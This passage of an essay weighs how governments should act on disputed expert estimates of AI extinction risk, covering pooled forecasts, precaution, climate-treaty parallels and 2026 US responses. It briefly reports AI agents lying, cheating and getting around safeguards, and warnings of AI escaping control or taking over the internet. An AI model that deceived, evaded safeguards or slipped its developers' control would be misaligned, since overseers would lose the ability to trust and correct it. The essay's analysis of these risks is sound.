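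Another weakness of polls is that they can record what the philosopher Steve Fuller calls "accidental consensus" (discussed by Miller), in which people each form the same belief for their own reasons. Fuller's main example is a random group of survey respondents, because pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question in the same way. Even if every AI researcher in the next survey answered 5%, that would be weaker evidence than a body of research in which they had worked out the figure together.

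### One set of estimates, three pooled figures

A government that can't tell which experts to trust might combine their estimates, but the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose five forecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at one in a million, 0.38%, 3%, 12% and 37%. The median is 3%, but the mean is about 10.5%. Such wide disagreement is realistic, since in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament a quarter of the AI experts gave about 0.25% or less and another quarter gave about 12% or more (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

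The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five answers divided by five, and the median is the middle answer. For the geometric mean of odds, the government turns each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). It then multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

| Method | Calculation | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.0001 + 0.38 + 3 + 12 + 37) ÷ 5 | 10.5% |
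| Median | The third of five answers | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | ⁵√(0.000001 × 0.0038 × 0.031 × 0.136 × 0.587) ≈ 0.0062 | 0.6% |

The highest combined figure, an arithmetic mean of 10.5%, is about 17 times the lowest, a geometric mean of odds of 0.6%, even though both use the same five forecasts. Most of the arithmetic mean comes from the forecaster who said 37%. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers. If the most sceptical forecaster had said one in a thousand instead of one in a million, it would rise to 2.4%, while the arithmetic mean would stay the same to one decimal place. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four said.

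The right way to combine five forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of them understands the situation and nobody can tell which, each has a one-in-five chance of being that person, and the overall probability is the arithmetic mean of their answers. If all five are estimating roughly from the same evidence, some ten times too high and others ten times too low, the geometric mean of their odds will usually be closer to the truth. AI researchers disagree about whether capable systems would seek power at all, which is more like the first case. But giving all five equal weight is also a judgment, so a government that publishes a pooled figure should include the separate answers and the method.

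### Should such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probability estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate the probability of a disaster is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. A second way is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody has an equivalent model of AI progress and how governments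 will respond to it. The remaining option is the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A forecaster with a good record might still deserve trust, but some doubt that a record could show skill at judging very small risks. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one reports it exactly and the other never goes below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, both common scoring rules.

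Those totals are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only about 1% of the questions are about events with less than a 1% chance of happening. A test of only rare events would be much quicker. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, none of which then happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so researchers could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. They would still need to show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI. The essay's stronger objection is that there is nothing similar to an AI catastrophe.

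Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. They doubt that numbers help politicians understand the risk. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, was only 15%.

Their main concern is political legitimacy. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible. They do not object to forecasts of milestones that people can check, such as AI's effect on jobs. They reject restrictions on developing AI, which they think would probably increase the risk.

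A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Their answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is reasonable when evidence will arrive in time to correct a mistake, but much less reasonable when the mistake could be irreversible.

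### The case for precaution

Precaution does not require a precise probability, only a view on whether the risk is high enough to justify a particular cost. A measure is worth taking when

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk that the measure removes × loss from the catastrophe > cost of the measure.

Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly one year of world output. If the rule costs $10 billion, it pays for itself when the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1%, because $10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.001. All three pooled figures in the table are above 0.1%, so the disagreement between forecasters does not affect the decision. If the rule costs $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 10%. Only the arithmetic mean is above that, so the decision would depend on the averaging method.

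These numbers are invented, but they show why experts with very different estimates can support the same modest precaution and still argue about a pause. Precaution becomes dangerous as a principle when people count the loss of every future generation as almost infinitely bad, because the threshold then falls almost to zero and any sacrifice seems justified to reduce any risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite.

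Costly precautions can also create dangers. Delaying AI development might postpone medical treatments or let a less careful developer take the lead. To be consistent, advocates of precaution have to count these dangers too, with probabilities that are just as hard to justify. The stronger argument for acting early is that a government can reverse some precautions, such as a testing requirement, if they prove pointless, but it can't reverse a permanent loss of human control.

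### Waiting for scientists to agree

In *Science and speculation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) sympathises with both sides of this argument. She works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and is far more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but she agrees with them that policy should depend on established science. She compares science to a court, which excludes some evidence that a perfectly rational person would use. Both are slow because they have to work for people with biases and conflicts of interest. She expects that if governments began acting on looser evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules.

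Climate science shows how slowly a consensus can form. In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause. Cotra puts the beginning of a scientific consensus about eighty years later, and the citation patterns described earlier suggest it took closer to a century. During those decades, Arrhenius's argument was speculative, but that would have been a poor reason to ignore it.

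Cotra thinks the same caution, applied to AI, has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because systems change faster than researchers can study them. Her own organisation, METR, had this problem. In a randomised trial, it found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced software developers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, it failed because developers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, to avoid the risk of having to do their usual work without AI.

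She still hopes that researchers can agree in time to support serious technical standards. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and everyone now knows the answers. Thousands of public examples show agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards to finish a task. In Goldman's terms, anyone can now check claims that only specialists could once judge, so outsiders can begin to compare forecasters' records.

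Cotra expects that AI itself may speed up the process, so that consensus is "dragged along at the speed of AI". That is plausible for experiments on AI systems, which take days or weeks. But she does not discuss the risk that, if many research teams rely on the same few models to analyse their data and review each other's papers, their agreement could come to resemble that of the hundred copyists. She also doesn't say how likely she thinks consensus is to arrive in time.

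### A climate treaty before the consensus

Governments made their first agreement on climate change before scientists were unanimous. In June 1992 more than 150 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. The IPCC did not attribute any of the observed warming to people until 1995. The convention states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures.

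The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change was easier to sign because it required little of governments. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate, but it set no binding limit on any country's emissions. AI researchers with different estimates of the risk can agree on more safety research for much the same reason.

Objections to binding limits on emissions were mostly about cost and foreign competition. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones such as China. A senator could vote for the resolution while accepting everything climate scientists said about the cause of warming. That December, negotiators in Kyoto agreed on limits for rich countries only, and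 the United States never ratified the treaty.

Agreement among climate scientists has not been enough to make governments accept large costs. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992, while that agreement has become almost complete. In February 2026 the US government repealed the endangerment finding, its legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. But emissions might have grown even more if scientists had remained divided, and many countries have adopted climate policies that would be hard to explain without the research.

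### How Washington answered the AI warnings

The Trump administration's response to the AI warnings also had little to do with how many experts agreed. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and to negotiate with authoritarian ones such as China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes the replies.

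President Trump's main reason for refusing was that the United States leads China in AI and must stay ahead. He also called the warnings "a hoax", said that robots would not take over the world, and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported that week that there was no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, but Trump did not mention this dispute in the remarks that Garekar quotes. The closest he came was making the "hoax" remark in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who considers the risks overblown.

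David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, questioned the companies' motives and accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He added that any company frightened by its own unreleased models was free to slow down, and that it would face huge legal claims if its products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump attacked the same companies, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His attack is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation, because the proposed rules could hardly both ruin these companies and protect them from rivals.

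The argument about China is more serious, because it could persuade someone who accepts that the danger is real. In June, Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The Senate objected to climate limits in 1997 on similar grounds, that restraint is pointless or harmful if a rival does not share it. This concern is as much a reason to seek an agreement with China as to race, and there was some sign that China was interested. Veiga notes that in July the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, warned of the need to keep AI from evading human control. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

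The administration has intervened more than Trump's language suggests. An executive order in June let companies choose whether to have the government review their new models. That same month, officials blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because they feared that users could bypass the cybersecurity safeguards. They had to use export-control law because no federal law deals specifically with AI safety. By October the administration had a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

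Officials seem more willing to act on cyberattacks, which have already happened, than on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably approve of that priority but not of the secrecy, since they want governments to justify their decisions in public. The government's source of expert advice is also becoming less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials asked staff at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. The centre will have a harder time passing Goldman's test of interests and biases if its staff answer to people who have publicly called the danger a hoax.

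On 30 November, Amodei tried again with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block risky training and impose a wait, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks, who still advises Trump, again called the plan regulatory capture. That objection is about who would benefit from the rules and doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

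Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The midterm elections in November may change that, since members of the new Congress have said they want stricter rules. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the president could veto any bill. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, and sees this threat as a chance to pass a milder law.

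### What the states required

Three states had passed their own laws before the September warnings. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements.

| State | In force from | What large AI developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
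| New York | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Meet requirements similar to those in the other two states and, from 2028, undergo annual independent audits |

None of these requirements depends on a particular estimate of extinction risk. Incident reports and audits would be useful even if AI never threatened anything larger than a company's computer network, so they come close to the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They would also produce some of the evidence AI researchers lack, including how often systems escape their developers' control. The requirements are probably too weak for anyone who shares Amodei's sense of urgency. The first Illinois audits will come after the six to 12 months in which he thought AI might become able to take over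 the internet.
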